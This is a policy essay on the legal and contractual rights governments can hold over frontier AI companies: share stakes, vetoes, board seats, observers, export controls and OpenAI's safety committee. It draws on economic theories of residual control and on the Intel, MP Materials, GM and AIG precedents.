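# Control rights governments can hold in frontier AI companies and infrastructure they help finance or permit

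## What a control right is, and how to tell a real one from a nominal one

Frontier AI companies are private firms that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Governments now lend to these firms, buy their shares, lease them land, issue their permits and use their products. Each of these relationships can give a government a control right, a legal power to decide, block or order something in a company. The right may come from a share certificate, a contract, a permit or a statute.

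A developer's decisions about deployment and safeguards affect the public most. Deployment means making a model available for use, inside or outside the company. Safeguards are the training, filters and terms of use that keep a model from helping with, say, a cyberattack. A government may have a right on paper over either decision and still be unable to change the outcome. Economists have studied this difference between formal rights and actual control since the 1980s, using coal mines, prisons and corporate boards as examples, and much of what they found also applies to AI companies.

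### The layers of a hybrid venture

A hybrid venture is a privately run AI company or facility that depends on public money, land, permits, chips or contracts. A typical one has four layers, and a different firm often owns each. The bottom layer is the site, a data centre with its land, permits and power supply. The second is the chips inside it, specialised processors that the operator buys or rents. The third is the model developer, which uses the chips to train a model and keeps the model weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone who holds the weights and has enough computing power can run the model. The top layer is the customers, including ministries and armed forces.

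A state can have a strong position in one layer of the AI supply chain and no rights in the next. The US government holds about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel and 15 percent of MP Materials, a rare-earths miner, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *America, Incorporated*. Neither holding gives it a vote in a company that trains frontier models. Britain has treated data centres as critical national infrastructure, a status that concerns the sites rather than the models. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) reports that India supplies public computing power to domestic developers and may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI. India's help with chips would then lead to a claim on the developer, but only because someone negotiated that claim. A state that provides infrastructure to a developer and wants a say over its models has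 to write that say into the contract. Without such a term, the state can still threaten to disrupt power or withhold permits, and the threat may work, but it reflects bargaining strength rather than a right to decide.

### Claims on profit, vetoes and directives

OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares, through a fund like the one that invests Alaska's oil wealth. Ziady (2026), in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*, put the value at about $42.6 billion. The company says the purpose is to let the public share in the gains from AI. Such a fund could grow very rich without giving the government any say over model releases. Kalash supports that separation. He wants votes capped or suspended and board seats avoided or left to independent trustees, because a government that is shareholder, customer and regulator at once has an obvious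 conflict of interest.

Private investors seldom settle for a share of profits alone, for reasons Hart gives in his Nobel lecture in economics, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017). A manager who owes an investor a share of the profit can still pay herself a large salary, reinvest the earnings or follow a strategy the investor dislikes, and no contract can list every such move in advance. So the investor asks for votes as well. A share of profits alone leaves a government exposed in the same way, though its worry may be a dangerous release rather than a missing dividend.

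Control rights come in two strengths. A veto right lets the state stop a decision that the company proposes. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* describes an example, the "golden share" in US Steel, which gives the US government a veto over plant closures and other decisions. A directive right is stronger because it lets the state order something the company has not proposed.

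Suppose a government can veto the release of new AI models. It can use that veto to delay a release, perhaps for three months while officials test the model. But the veto is useless if the government wants the developer to remove a safeguard or a term of use, perhaps because a ministry has a use for the model that the safeguard prevents. A developer that wants to keep its safeguards will propose nothing for the government to veto.

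### Residual control

*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) divides contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract spells out, and residual rights, which cover everything else. It defines ownership as the purchase of the residual rights. Its simplest example is a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. If the publisher then learns that another print run would be profitable, and the contract has no provision for one, the owner of the press decides whether it happens.

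Hart's example is a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter, but the contract doesn't mention it. The mine may lawfully deliver cheaper, high-ash coal, and it can charge heavily for switching because the plant has nowhere else to go. If the plant had bought the mine at the outset, it could order low-ash coal and dismiss a manager who refused. But ownership also weakens the mine manager's incentive to look for improvements, since the manager must ask permission for each one and may see the owner take the gains.

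A government that contracts with an AI developer is in the same position as the power plant. It can require the model to pass a named test before release, but it cannot list in advance the abilities an untrained model will have or the safeguards they will need. The developer owns the weights, so it decides whatever the contract leaves out.

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, applied this to public services, mainly prisons. A prison manager can put effort x into cutting costs. The effort saves c(x) but lowers quality by b(x), for instance because the new guards are low-paid and untrained, and the contract is too vague to forbid it. The best level of effort for society is where c′(x) − b′(x) = 1, so that the last unit saves just enough to cover both itself and the harm to quality. A private contractor who controls the prison needs nobody's approval for the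 saving and does not bear the harm, so he keeps cutting until c′(x) = 1, which is too far. A public manager would have to ask the government first. Because the contractor also has a stronger incentive than a public employee to find real improvements, the three economists favour private provision for refuse collection, though they doubt it for maximum-security prisons. AI safeguards look more like prisons than refuse collection, because their quality is hard to specify and a developer in a hurry saves time by skimping on it.

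Owning the property may give a government less control than one would expect. Hart and colleagues note that a government which owns a prison but sells the right to run it for a number of years gives up residual control for that term. Similarly, a state that leases out public land or a public data centre keeps only the control it reserves in the lease until the lease ends.

One objection to the theory concerns why contracts have gaps. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that fully rational parties could write contracts with built-in truth-telling games, which would make ownership unnecessary. Hart replies that he knows of no such contract in practice, and he has since dropped the assumption of full rationality. Another weakness matters more for AI. Buying the mine is worth little if its manager is indispensable, because she can then demand a huge pay rise before she obeys. Similarly, a state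 that acquired a developer's weights and data centres would still need engineers who understood them.

### Control without ownership

In Grossman and Hart's definition, the owner keeps all rights that he has not given away and that the government has not taken by force. Unlike any other party to a contract, the state can use legislation to remove a particular right from an owner without buying anything. Some writers on AI policy build on this and expect "soft nationalization". They argue that governments care mainly about particular uses of AI, such as cyber operations, weapons and the denial of technology to rivals, and can get the control they want by combining measures such as audits, security rules and limits on customers, without the litigation that would come with taking over companies worth trillions of dollars.

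In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from Anthropic, a developer in which the government held no stake. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the order barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the models, and that the company switched both off for its customers. According to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), the department issued the order on 12 June, eased it for some trusted organisations two weeks later and lifted it by the end of the month. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The order was close to a hold request, though customers already had access to the models. Around the same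 time, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the White House asked it to, even though a request is not a control right.

The episode does not settle how far such powers extend. An export control is a specific right that lets a government keep a model from certain people but not rewrite the model's safeguards. A government that came to see AI as a danger to the whole country might also want the residual rights, and would then be less deterred by the expense of a takeover. Kalash argues that the nationalization of AI has already begun, but he counts subsidies and wealth funds as part of it, along with vetoes and export controls, and subsidies and wealth funds need not give a government any control.

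### Formal and real authority

The government issued the June order after a company, which CNN identified as Amazon, told it of a way around Fable's guardrails. Anthropic disputed the finding and said the weaknesses were simple ones that other public models shared. The government had the power to act, but it relied on one company's word over another's for the facts.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model this situation. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, an overseer and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike until someone investigates them. Here the overseer is the state, the subordinate is the company, and each project is a way of releasing an AI model. The state learns what each option would bring with probability E, and the company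 with probability e. Each can raise its own probability only with more effort. If the state knows, it picks the option it likes best. If only the company knows, it recommends its own favourite, and the state approves because choosing for itself could lead to something worse. If neither knows, nothing is released.

The company therefore decides in effect with probability (1 − E)e, even though the state holds the formal right. For example, the state might find out one time in ten (E = 0.1) and the company eight times in ten (e = 0.8). The second column of figures shows what would happen if the company held the formal right and the probabilities stayed the same.

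| Who in effect decides | State holds the formal right | Company holds the formal right |
|---|---|---|
| State | E = 10% | (1 − e)E = 2% |
| Company | (1 − E)e = 72% | e = 80% |
| Neither knows enough to act | (1 − E)(1 − e) = 18% | 18% |

Moving the formal right from the company to the state changes who decides in only 8 percent of cases, those in which both sides know the facts (E × e = 0.08). In those cases, the state can overrule a company that would otherwise have decided.

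How much the state loses by this depends on how closely its interests match the company's. Suppose the company's favourite option gives the state, on average, a fraction α of what the state's own favourite would. Before subtracting the cost of investigating, the state gets E + (1 − E)eα of the best possible result. That is about 75 percent when α = 0.9 and 46 percent when α = 0.5.

The obvious remedy is for the state to learn more, but in the model the company may not help. Let β be the share of its own best result that the company would get if the state chose. The company gains from a better-informed state only if β is greater than e. At e = 0.8, it will volunteer what it knows only if the state's choice would give it more than 80 percent of what it wants. Closer supervision also weakens the company's motive to investigate, though probably less so for AI developers, who have commercial reasons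 to study their models anyway. Aghion and Tirole add that this weakening disappears where both sides know beforehand what counts as misconduct, as with embezzlement, so more checking leads to better behaviour. That applies to compliance with a written safety rule, but usually not to judging whether a new model is fit for release.

Time pressure and heavy workloads lower E further. An overseer with many subordinates can study each one less closely, and the shorter a product's useful life, the stronger the reason to approve it without examining it. When several overseers have different aims, each may use a veto, or the company may play them off against one another.

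The model understates the power of an ignorant overseer because it assumes that the state would rather have any of the serious options than none. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole drop this assumption and let one option do the overseer real harm. An overseer who knows nothing can then refuse consent until the subordinate produces evidence that rules out the harmful option, provided that the overseer can check the evidence. This is the best case for a right to hold a release. A government with a veto needs to be able to wait and to tell a sound test result from a poor one, but it need not understand an AI model as well as its maker does. The same reasoning does not support the change request, because officials must know what a safeguard does and what will happen without it to order its removal sensibly, and the company has most of that knowledge.

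### Five questions for any lever

The theory suggests five things to ask of any right that a government holds or is thinking of acquiring.

1. Which decision does it reach? A right in the chip layer may stop at the chips, and a right over "major transactions" may leave out the release of a model. Whatever the text omits stays with the owner.
2. Does the state learn in time? An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to submit their most powerful models for review 30 days before release, as Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* reports. That would raise E at the right moment, but the review is voluntary.
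3. Can the state block, order, or only be heard? The hold request takes a power to block and the change request a power to order. A seat in the room with no vote supplies neither, though it may supply information.
4. What follows a refusal, and how fast? A fine two years later does not delay a release. Some decisions also cannot be undone: a government can have a hosted model switched off, but it cannot call back weights that thousands of people have already copied.
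5. Does the right survive a lawsuit, a renegotiation and a change of government? In Anthropic's separate quarrel with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a US judge threw out the directive, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026).

A control right's record of use only partly answers these questions. One could count how often an overseer has overruled a company, but Aghion and Tirole warn that subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. An unused veto may have no force, or it may be why the company never proposed something the state would have blocked. To tell which, one has to know what the company wanted to do before it knew the state's view, and companies seldom publish that.

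## Ordinary shares: what a government stake does and does not decide

A government that buys ordinary shares gets the same votes as any other holder. Under Delaware law, which governs most large US companies, shareholders elect the directors. They also vote on mergers, on selling substantially all of the company's assets and on changes to the charter, which sets out the classes of shares and their rights. They can put other proposals to a meeting, but most of these only advise the board. The directors run the business and leave most of it to managers.

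Shareholders therefore have no vote on when a new model is released or which safeguards it has. An investor who wants to delay a release must persuade the directors or win enough votes to replace them at a meeting that may be months away. A government may also have given up control of its votes when it bought the shares, as the US government did at Intel.

### Intel: votes promised to the board

The Commerce Department had promised Intel grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support domestic chipmaking. On 22 August 2025, Intel and the department agreed that the government would instead use $8.87 billion of this money to buy Intel shares. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US securities regulator, sets out the terms.

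The government was to receive up to 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, at an average price of $20.47 a share, which was below the market price. It got 274.6 million at closing, and the other 158.7 million went into escrow until Intel receives its money from Secure Enclave, a programme for making military chips. Intel called the stake "passive ownership", with no board seat and no governance or information rights.

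The department must vote for the board's nominees and any other proposals the board recommends, and against any it does not recommend. It may vote freely only if a proposal would breach the share agreement, damage Intel's relationship with the government or make it harder for Intel to meet its obligations under the agreement. These exceptions protect the deal itself, and none concerns what Intel makes or sells. The government's shares therefore strengthen the board, and Intel warned its other shareholders that their influence would shrink.

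The agreement also contains a warrant, a right to buy 240.5 million more shares at $20 each. The government can use it only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51 percent within five years. The warrant does not let the government block that change, but it can penalize Intel's other shareholders for it by an amount that depends on the share price. At $40 a share, the government could pay $4.8 billion for shares worth about $9.6 billion, at the other shareholders' expense. At $20 or less, the warrant would deter nothing. The government also cannot easily threaten to sell its stake to a hostile investor, because it had to keep its shares for a year and may then sell them only through broad public offerings.

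In exchange for the shares, the government gave up several rights it already had. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) on the closing of the deal, the department dropped the project milestones Intel had to reach before being paid, the government's share of the projects' surplus cash, and workforce rules that went beyond the law. It kept limits on expanding chip production in certain foreign countries, on research and licensing with certain foreign entities, on some changes of control, and on spending the grants on dividends or share buybacks. If Intel breaches these limits, it may have to repay the grant money. These grant conditions restrict Intel's conduct more directly than the 9.9 percent stake does.

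### MP Materials: the buyer behind the shareholder

A month earlier, the Pentagon had made a different kind of deal with MP Materials, the only company mining rare earths in the United States. MP Materials (2025) reported a $400 million purchase of preferred stock, up to $350 million more to follow, a $150 million loan, and ten-year price and purchase commitments. The often-quoted 15 percent stake is what the Pentagon would own after converting all its preferred stock and exercising its warrant (Mining Weekly, 2025).

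The commercial terms of the Pentagon's deal with MP Materials probably matter more than the shares. The Pentagon guaranteed the company $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, which is used in strong magnets, when the market price was about $63, according to Argus Media's *US DoD to invest $400mn in rare earth producer MP* (2025). It also agreed to take all the magnets from a planned factory. A company with one customer for a factory's whole output will listen to that customer about quality, timing and expansion, however many votes the customer holds. The deal also includes profit sharing, so the Pentagon may recover some of its support in good years (Kannan, Handler and Lange, *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership*, 2025).

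The commitments bind the Pentagon too. Unless the contract allows it, the Pentagon cannot stop buying early because it dislikes a management decision. Its leverage was greatest before it signed, and will return when MP Materials wants more money or a renewal. A government that promised to buy an AI developer's services for ten years would be in a similar position, so it would need to settle its terms on safeguards before making the promise.

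### The proposals for AI developers

OpenAI offered the US government a 5 percent stake days after Washington delayed the company's GPT-5.6 model, as Tom's Hardware noted. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks in early July as very preliminary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted rival developers to contribute the same share, but none had agreed. The offer did not include board seats, according to Chivers's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026).

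Where the government puts its shares could determine who votes them. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025. A fund could vote its shares as a block, but shares spread across millions of accounts could be voted that way only if someone voted on the children's behalf. The White House had not said how much it wanted to own or what it would do with a stake.

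Senator Bernie Sanders instead proposed a compulsory transfer of shares. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would tax companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, computing hardware, large models or advanced robotics. Each company would pay in newly issued shares until the government held half of it. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to issue another 100 to the government. A company that paid too little would owe enough shares to raise the government's stake to 60 percent.

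A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would choose its members from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. The commission would place as many representatives on each board as its votes allowed. These representatives could put worker welfare, public safety and other listed goals above the company's finances without being liable to other shareholders, which would change the usual duties of directors.

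Neither plan had become law by the autumn. Roll Call (2026) thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. SAN reported in July that the bill had received no committee hearing and that OpenAI's proposed fund would probably also need an act of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), published in late August, notes that companies or their shareholders might challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional, and that no details of the White House's own discussions were public as of July. In November, Wu's *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (2026) still treated the bill as a proposal.

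### What 5, 10 and 50 percent can carry or block

The table assumes an imaginary developer with a billion shares. In the first version, every share has one vote. In the second, the founders own 100 million special shares with ten votes each, and the other 900 million shares have one vote each. The founders then own 10 percent of the company but hold 1 billion of its 1.9 billion votes, or 52.6 percent. In the first three rows, the government buys existing one-vote shares. In the last row, it receives new shares in every class, as the Sanders bill requires.

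| Government's holding | Its votes if all shares are equal | Its votes if founders have ten-vote shares |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 50%, bought as one-vote shares | 50% | 26.3% |
| 50% of every class, newly issued | 50% | 50% |

A merger normally needs a majority of all outstanding votes. If every share carries equal votes and a government with 5 percent votes against, the board must win about 53 percent of the remaining votes. If the government holds 10 percent, the board must win about 56 percent. A stake of either size therefore decides only close votes. A government with 50 percent can block any merger, but it cannot approve one without the support of at least one other shareholder.

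Founders with ten-vote shares can outvote the government even after it has bought half the company, so they can elect the directors and approve mergers on their own. The government would hold more than half of the ordinary class, so under Delaware law it could block charter changes that damaged that class's rights. This would protect its investment but give it no say over models. At OpenAI, the non-profit foundation kept the power to appoint and remove directors when the company reorganised in October 2025, so a government with 5 percent of the ordinary shares could not choose any directors.

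The Sanders bill gets around such arrangements by taking half of each class of shares. In the example, the government would receive 100 million new ten-vote shares and 900 million ordinary ones, and the founders' share of the votes would fall from 52.6 to 26.3 percent. The government might then control more than half of the board, because the candidates with the most votes usually win board elections and some shareholders never vote. If holders of two-fifths of the other votes did not vote, the government would cast 62.5 percent of the votes counted and could elect every director.

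A government that controls the board can enforce both the hold request and the change request, because directors can tell managers to delay a model or remove one of its safeguards. However, one clause of the bill could limit this power by forbidding the commission to use its votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates how they compete. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but if the commission made several developers postpone their models together, a court might well find that it had broken this rule. Delaying a single developer would be legally safer, though it would leave its rivals free to go ahead.

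### Whether a shareholder state regulates less or meddles more

The senator argues that regulation leaves the main decisions to a few executives, while voting shares would let the public block harmful decisions and press for better ones. The theory of residual control partly supports him, because a board can act on dangers that legislators did not foresee. But his argument depends on a stake large enough to choose directors. It gives little support for a 5 percent holding and none for a holding with the voting terms of the government's Intel stake.

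Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier share Senator Bernie Sanders's aim but expect public ownership to work against it. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that a state that profits from AI companies has a reason to remove regulations, suppress competition and encourage careless use of AI. If Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion, the fund's stake in it would double too, and the fund's managers would want chip sales at home and abroad as much as any private investor. They suspect that AI billionaires are open to public stakes because they expect to gain more from favourable policy than they give up in shares. As precedents, they cite US public pension funds and Norway, whose oil holdings do not seem to have made oil companies greener.

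Norway is limited evidence for the effect of owning shares, because its government also taxes oil heavily and would depend on the industry even if it owned no shares. The US government likewise already takes 21 percent of an AI company's taxable profit in federal corporate tax. A 5 percent stake would add a claim on 5 percent of the remainder, raising the government's interest in each dollar of profit from 21 to about 25 percent. A 50 percent stake would raise it to about 60 percent. On these figures, OpenAI's offer would change the government's incentives only slightly, while the Sanders bill would change them substantially. Taxing AI companies, as Sanders and Schneier prefer, also gives the state a reason to want them to grow.

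Shares may still influence officials out of proportion to the money involved. A share price can fall on the day a government restricts a model, while lost tax revenue shows up later and is hard to trace to the decision. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that even 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. If the government had owned part of Anthropic in June 2026, its export order would have put some of its own money at risk.

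R Street, a free-market think tank, fears that a shareholder state would interfere too much. Its best example is Renault. A new French law gave long-term shareholders, including the state, double votes unless a company opted out, and in 2015 the carmaker's board proposed keeping one vote per share. French law requires two-thirds of the votes cast for such a change. The government blocked it after spending about $1.3 billion to raise its stake temporarily from 15 to almost 20 percent. A stake of about that size can be enough when turnout is low, since a fifth of all shares makes up a third of the votes cast if 60 percent of shares vote.

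The Renault vote concerned who would hold power at the company, not operational decisions such as which cars to build. At Airbus, government involvement came closer to operations. After production of the A380 airliner fell two years behind schedule in 2006, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country's factories would lose jobs. Airbus's chief executive called such interference "a poison". It is hard to know how much of this influence came from shares, since both governments also lent to Airbus and bought its aircraft.

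R Street's third case, Deutsche Telekom, fits Sanders and Schneier's argument better than R Street's own. By R Street's account, the German state kept a large stake after privatisation, and the company used its political backing to win rules that protected its old copper network from competition. Germany then fell behind other European countries in broadband. The comparison is loose, because those countries differed in more than who owned the telephone company. But it suggests that a state can regulate a company leniently and still press it over jobs or factories.

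Governments can limit politicians' control over the shares. The Hoover Institution points to Canada's public pension fund, which selects directors through a process that favours expertise over party, and whose governing law cannot change without broad agreement between the provinces and the federal government. Such a fund is harder for a minister to use in a dispute with a company. It is also harder to use to hold back a model, unless its managers have a mandate to put public safety ahead of returns, like the one the Sanders bill would give its commission.

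## Government-appointed directors and board observers

A government whose shares carry too few votes to elect a director can still get a board seat by law or by contract. The seat gives it information that ordinary shareholders never see. The director also votes, but is usually one of about ten and must vote in the company's interest. A board observer attends meetings without a vote but is freer to put the government first.

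### How a state gets a seat

The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 set up Comsat, a private company to run the American part of a global satellite network. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors with the Senate's consent, telephone and telegraph companies elected six, and the other shareholders elected six. Senator Sanders's bill would similarly put public representatives on AI companies' boards.

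More often, a government negotiates for a board seat when it lends or invests. A shareholder agreement sets how many directors the government may name and commits the company to nominate them, usually until the government's stake falls below a certain size. The US Treasury made such an agreement with General Motors in 2009. A Chinese state investor got a board seat at a ByteDance subsidiary along with a 1 percent stake.

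A government can also gain board seats when a company misses dividend payments on preferred shares. These shares pay a fixed dividend before ordinary shareholders receive anything, and they often carry no votes in normal times. If the company misses a set number of dividends, the holders may elect directors until it has paid what it owes. The US Treasury included this term in the preferred shares it bought from banks during the 2008 financial crisis.

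### What a director sees, and whom a director serves

*Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (Hardiman, 2019), an opinion of the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, lists the functions of a board: selecting senior officers, controlling their pay, delegating authority to them, making high-level policy, deciding on financing and supervising the whole enterprise. The list does not include releasing products, which executives decide unless the board reserves that decision for itself. A government-appointed director may therefore hear of a new model only after executives have set a release date. On a ten-member board, she would then need five colleagues to vote with her to block the release.

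A government-appointed director gains more from her access to information than from her vote. A director of a Delaware company may inspect its books and records for any purpose reasonably related to her position, which gives her far more access than a shareholder can demand. She could ask for a model's test results, for example, and learn much of what the executives know.

A government-appointed director owes the company duties of care and loyalty. Care means informing herself before she decides. Loyalty means acting for the company and its shareholders as a whole, so she cannot simply follow the instructions of the government that chose her. Suppose a ministry asks her to vote for delaying a model. She may do so if she honestly believes that a flawed release would bring lawsuits or ruin the company's reputation, but not merely because the delay helps the ministry's diplomacy. If the ministry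 wants a safeguard removed, she likewise has to consider whether the company would be better off without it.

Directors of a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, have more freedom to consider interests other than shareholders'. Delaware law requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. A government-appointed director could therefore give weight to public safety, but so could every other director, and the government's wishes would still have no special standing.

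A government-appointed director's duty of loyalty also limits what she can tell the government. Board papers are confidential, and a director normally needs the company's permission to show them to outsiders. But Delaware's Court of Chancery has generally let a shareholder see what a director sees where everyone understood that the director represented that shareholder. The court also lets a board withhold legal advice from a director once their interests clearly conflict. A government investigation of the company may create that conflict, and the director could then lose access to the advice when officials most want it.

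A statute or contract can set government-appointed directors' reporting duties in advance. In 1864, Congress gave the Union Pacific railway five government directors, put at least one on every board committee, and required them to answer the interior secretary's questions. The directors still failed to prevent insiders from overcharging the railway through their own construction firm, Crédit Mobilier.

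### Observers

Investors who do not want a director's duties, or cannot get a board seat, often ask for an observer instead. An observer can usually attend board meetings, receive the papers and join the discussion, but not vote, as Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland M&A Update* (2019) explains. These rights depend on the agreement between the company and the investor. Kirkland & Ellis advises both to spell out the observer's rights and obligations at the outset, because the courts have not settled them.

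In *Obasi*, which concerned one part of that question, buyers of shares in Tibet Pharmaceuticals sued two non-voting board observers chosen by the investment bank handling the sale. Tibet had sold 3 million shares to the public at $5.50 each without disclosing that the Chinese manufacturer it controlled had defaulted on a government loan. Under US securities law, directors and anyone named as "performing similar functions" can be liable for false statements in the offering document. Tibet had warned in that document that the observers might "significantly influence" the board's decisions.

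Hardiman held that the two men's possible influence on the board was not the same as having been given power. They could not vote, they were aligned with the bank rather than the company, and their terms ended automatically, so shareholders could not vote them out. He compared them to a respected investment analyst, who may sway a board without being anything like a director. One of the three judges dissented. The ruling covers only liability under that provision, but its reasoning fits a government observer well, because the observer serves the government and has no formal power over the company.

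Observer agreements also commonly let the board send the observer out while it takes legal advice. A company's private conversations with its lawyers are privileged, so an opponent in court cannot demand to see them, but an outsider's presence can forfeit that protection. Directors debating whether a dangerous model is lawful to release will probably want a lawyer present, so a government observer could miss the most important part of the meeting. Because observers cannot vote, they are useful mainly to a government that has another power, such as an export control, and needs to know when to use it.

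### Comsat, General Motors and AIG

The Comsat Act did not say what the president's three directors should do differently from the other twelve, who could outvote them. In a 1965 *Harvard Law Review* article, law professor Herman Schwartz doubted that such directors could do much to protect the public interest. The Act gave the government firmer control through the Federal Communications Commission, which regulated Comsat's rates and had to approve its borrowing and later share issues.

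The US Treasury received about 61 percent of the reorganised General Motors in July 2009 and could initially name ten of its thirteen directors, but it chose not to use this power to direct operations. Under the principles it published for its holdings, the Treasury would vote on core matters, such as the choice of directors and major transactions, but stay out of daily management, and no government employee would sit on the board. Later that year, the new board pushed out the chief executive, Fritz Henderson.

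The government had removed his predecessor, Rick Wagoner, in March 2009, before it owned any shares. Officials asked him to resign when General Motors needed more federal loans to survive. They had this leverage because the company could not borrow elsewhere, so an AI developer with many willing investors would be harder to pressure.

The government held its voting shares in the insurer AIG through a trust. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent AIG up to $85 billion in September 2008, and AIG issued preferred shares with almost four-fifths of the votes. Three independent trustees held those shares for the Treasury's benefit and decided how to vote them, including in elections of directors. This kept officials who regulated and lent to financial companies from running one of them. It also meant that a Treasury secretary who wanted AIG to change its plans could not simply instruct the trustees.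 The Treasury appointed two directors itself only in April 2010, after AIG had missed four quarterly dividends on other preferred shares.

### Banks that missed their dividends

The bank rescue provides better evidence because it applied the same rule to hundreds of companies. Under the Capital Purchase Program, the Treasury bought preferred shares in 707 banks, most of which owed it a dividend of 5 percent a year. The Treasury could ask a bank to admit a board observer after five missed quarterly payments, and had the right to appoint two directors after six.

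The programme created moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Pezone (2023) points out in *The Carrot and the Stick* that a bank that expects cheap public money in a crisis has less reason to keep enough capital of its own. The threat of unwanted directors might make the money less attractive and encourage banks to pay what they owed.

*The Carrot and the Stick* (Mücke, Pelizzon, Pezone and colleagues, 2024) tested whether banks tried to avoid government-appointed directors by counting how many payments each bank missed. If banks had not minded the directors, the number that stopped at five missed payments should have fitted smoothly between the numbers that stopped at four and at six. Instead, the distribution had a sharp break at five. Banks apparently found the money for one more dividend when missing it would have let the Treasury appoint directors.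 A bank that had received $100 million owed $1.25 million a quarter, a small amount to pay to keep control of its board a little longer. Since the Treasury could send an observer after the fifth missed payment, the break also suggests that banks minded directors more than observers.

The study also found that banks performed better and paid their chief executives less after the Treasury appointed directors. This is weaker evidence than the break at five, because a bank that has missed six dividends is in serious trouble, and some such banks recover regardless of who joins the board. The Treasury also did not use its right at every bank that qualified, and it may have picked those where a director could help. The 2021 working paper, *The carrot and the stick*, claimed that the appointments "led to" these improvements and to higher stock market valuations. The abstract of the published version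 uses the more cautious "associated with" and omits the valuations.

A government could include a similar term in a loan to an AI developer, giving the government board seats only if the developer breaks a promise. The prospect of those appointments might influence the company even if the government never made any. Breaches of a safety duty are easier to dispute than missed dividends, so the trigger would have to be equally clear, such as failing to report a serious incident within three days. The threat would also encourage only the conduct that the trigger measured. Banks paid their dividends to avoid government-appointed directors, but this did not necessarily make them more careful lenders.

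### OpenAI's promises to Delaware and California

The closest AI example is a committee at OpenAI, though no government appoints its members. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that could raise money more easily. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could have challenged the plan. Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, in this case "all of humanity", and California's supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Both let the reorganisation go ahead in October 2025 in exchange for promises set out in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

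The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still chooses the corporation's directors. A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board oversees safety in the development and deployment of models. The committee can require measures to reduce risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow the release. The California memorandum also calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security.

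The computer scientist Zico Kolter chairs the committee, which belongs to a different board from the corporation's. He is not allowed to be a director of the corporation, but he may attend all meetings of its board and committees as an observer. He also receives the directors' papers, including any additional safety information they get.

On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' profits. This rule is stricter than the balancing Delaware law normally requires of such a company, and it removes the main reason a loyal director would have to approve a lucrative but dangerous release.

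These powers cover the hold request. They also include a limited directive right, because the committee can order a safeguard that the company has not proposed. They do not cover a ministry's change request to remove a safeguard, unless the removal would reduce risk.

### Why a committee can stop a release

OpenAI's committee can stop a release because its mandate explicitly covers that decision, whereas a lone director has to get the subject onto the board's agenda and then win a majority. The committee had only four members in late 2025, and the corporation cannot outvote it because the committee belongs to the non-profit. A government could try to negotiate for seats on a committee with the same powers. Delaware law allows a company's charter to give one director more votes than the others, so a charter could give a single seat a veto over releases. Government-approved directors at some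 foreign-owned defence contractors also have special written duties. Six technology companies promised board committees in an accord they signed at the White House in September 2026, but the accord is voluntary.

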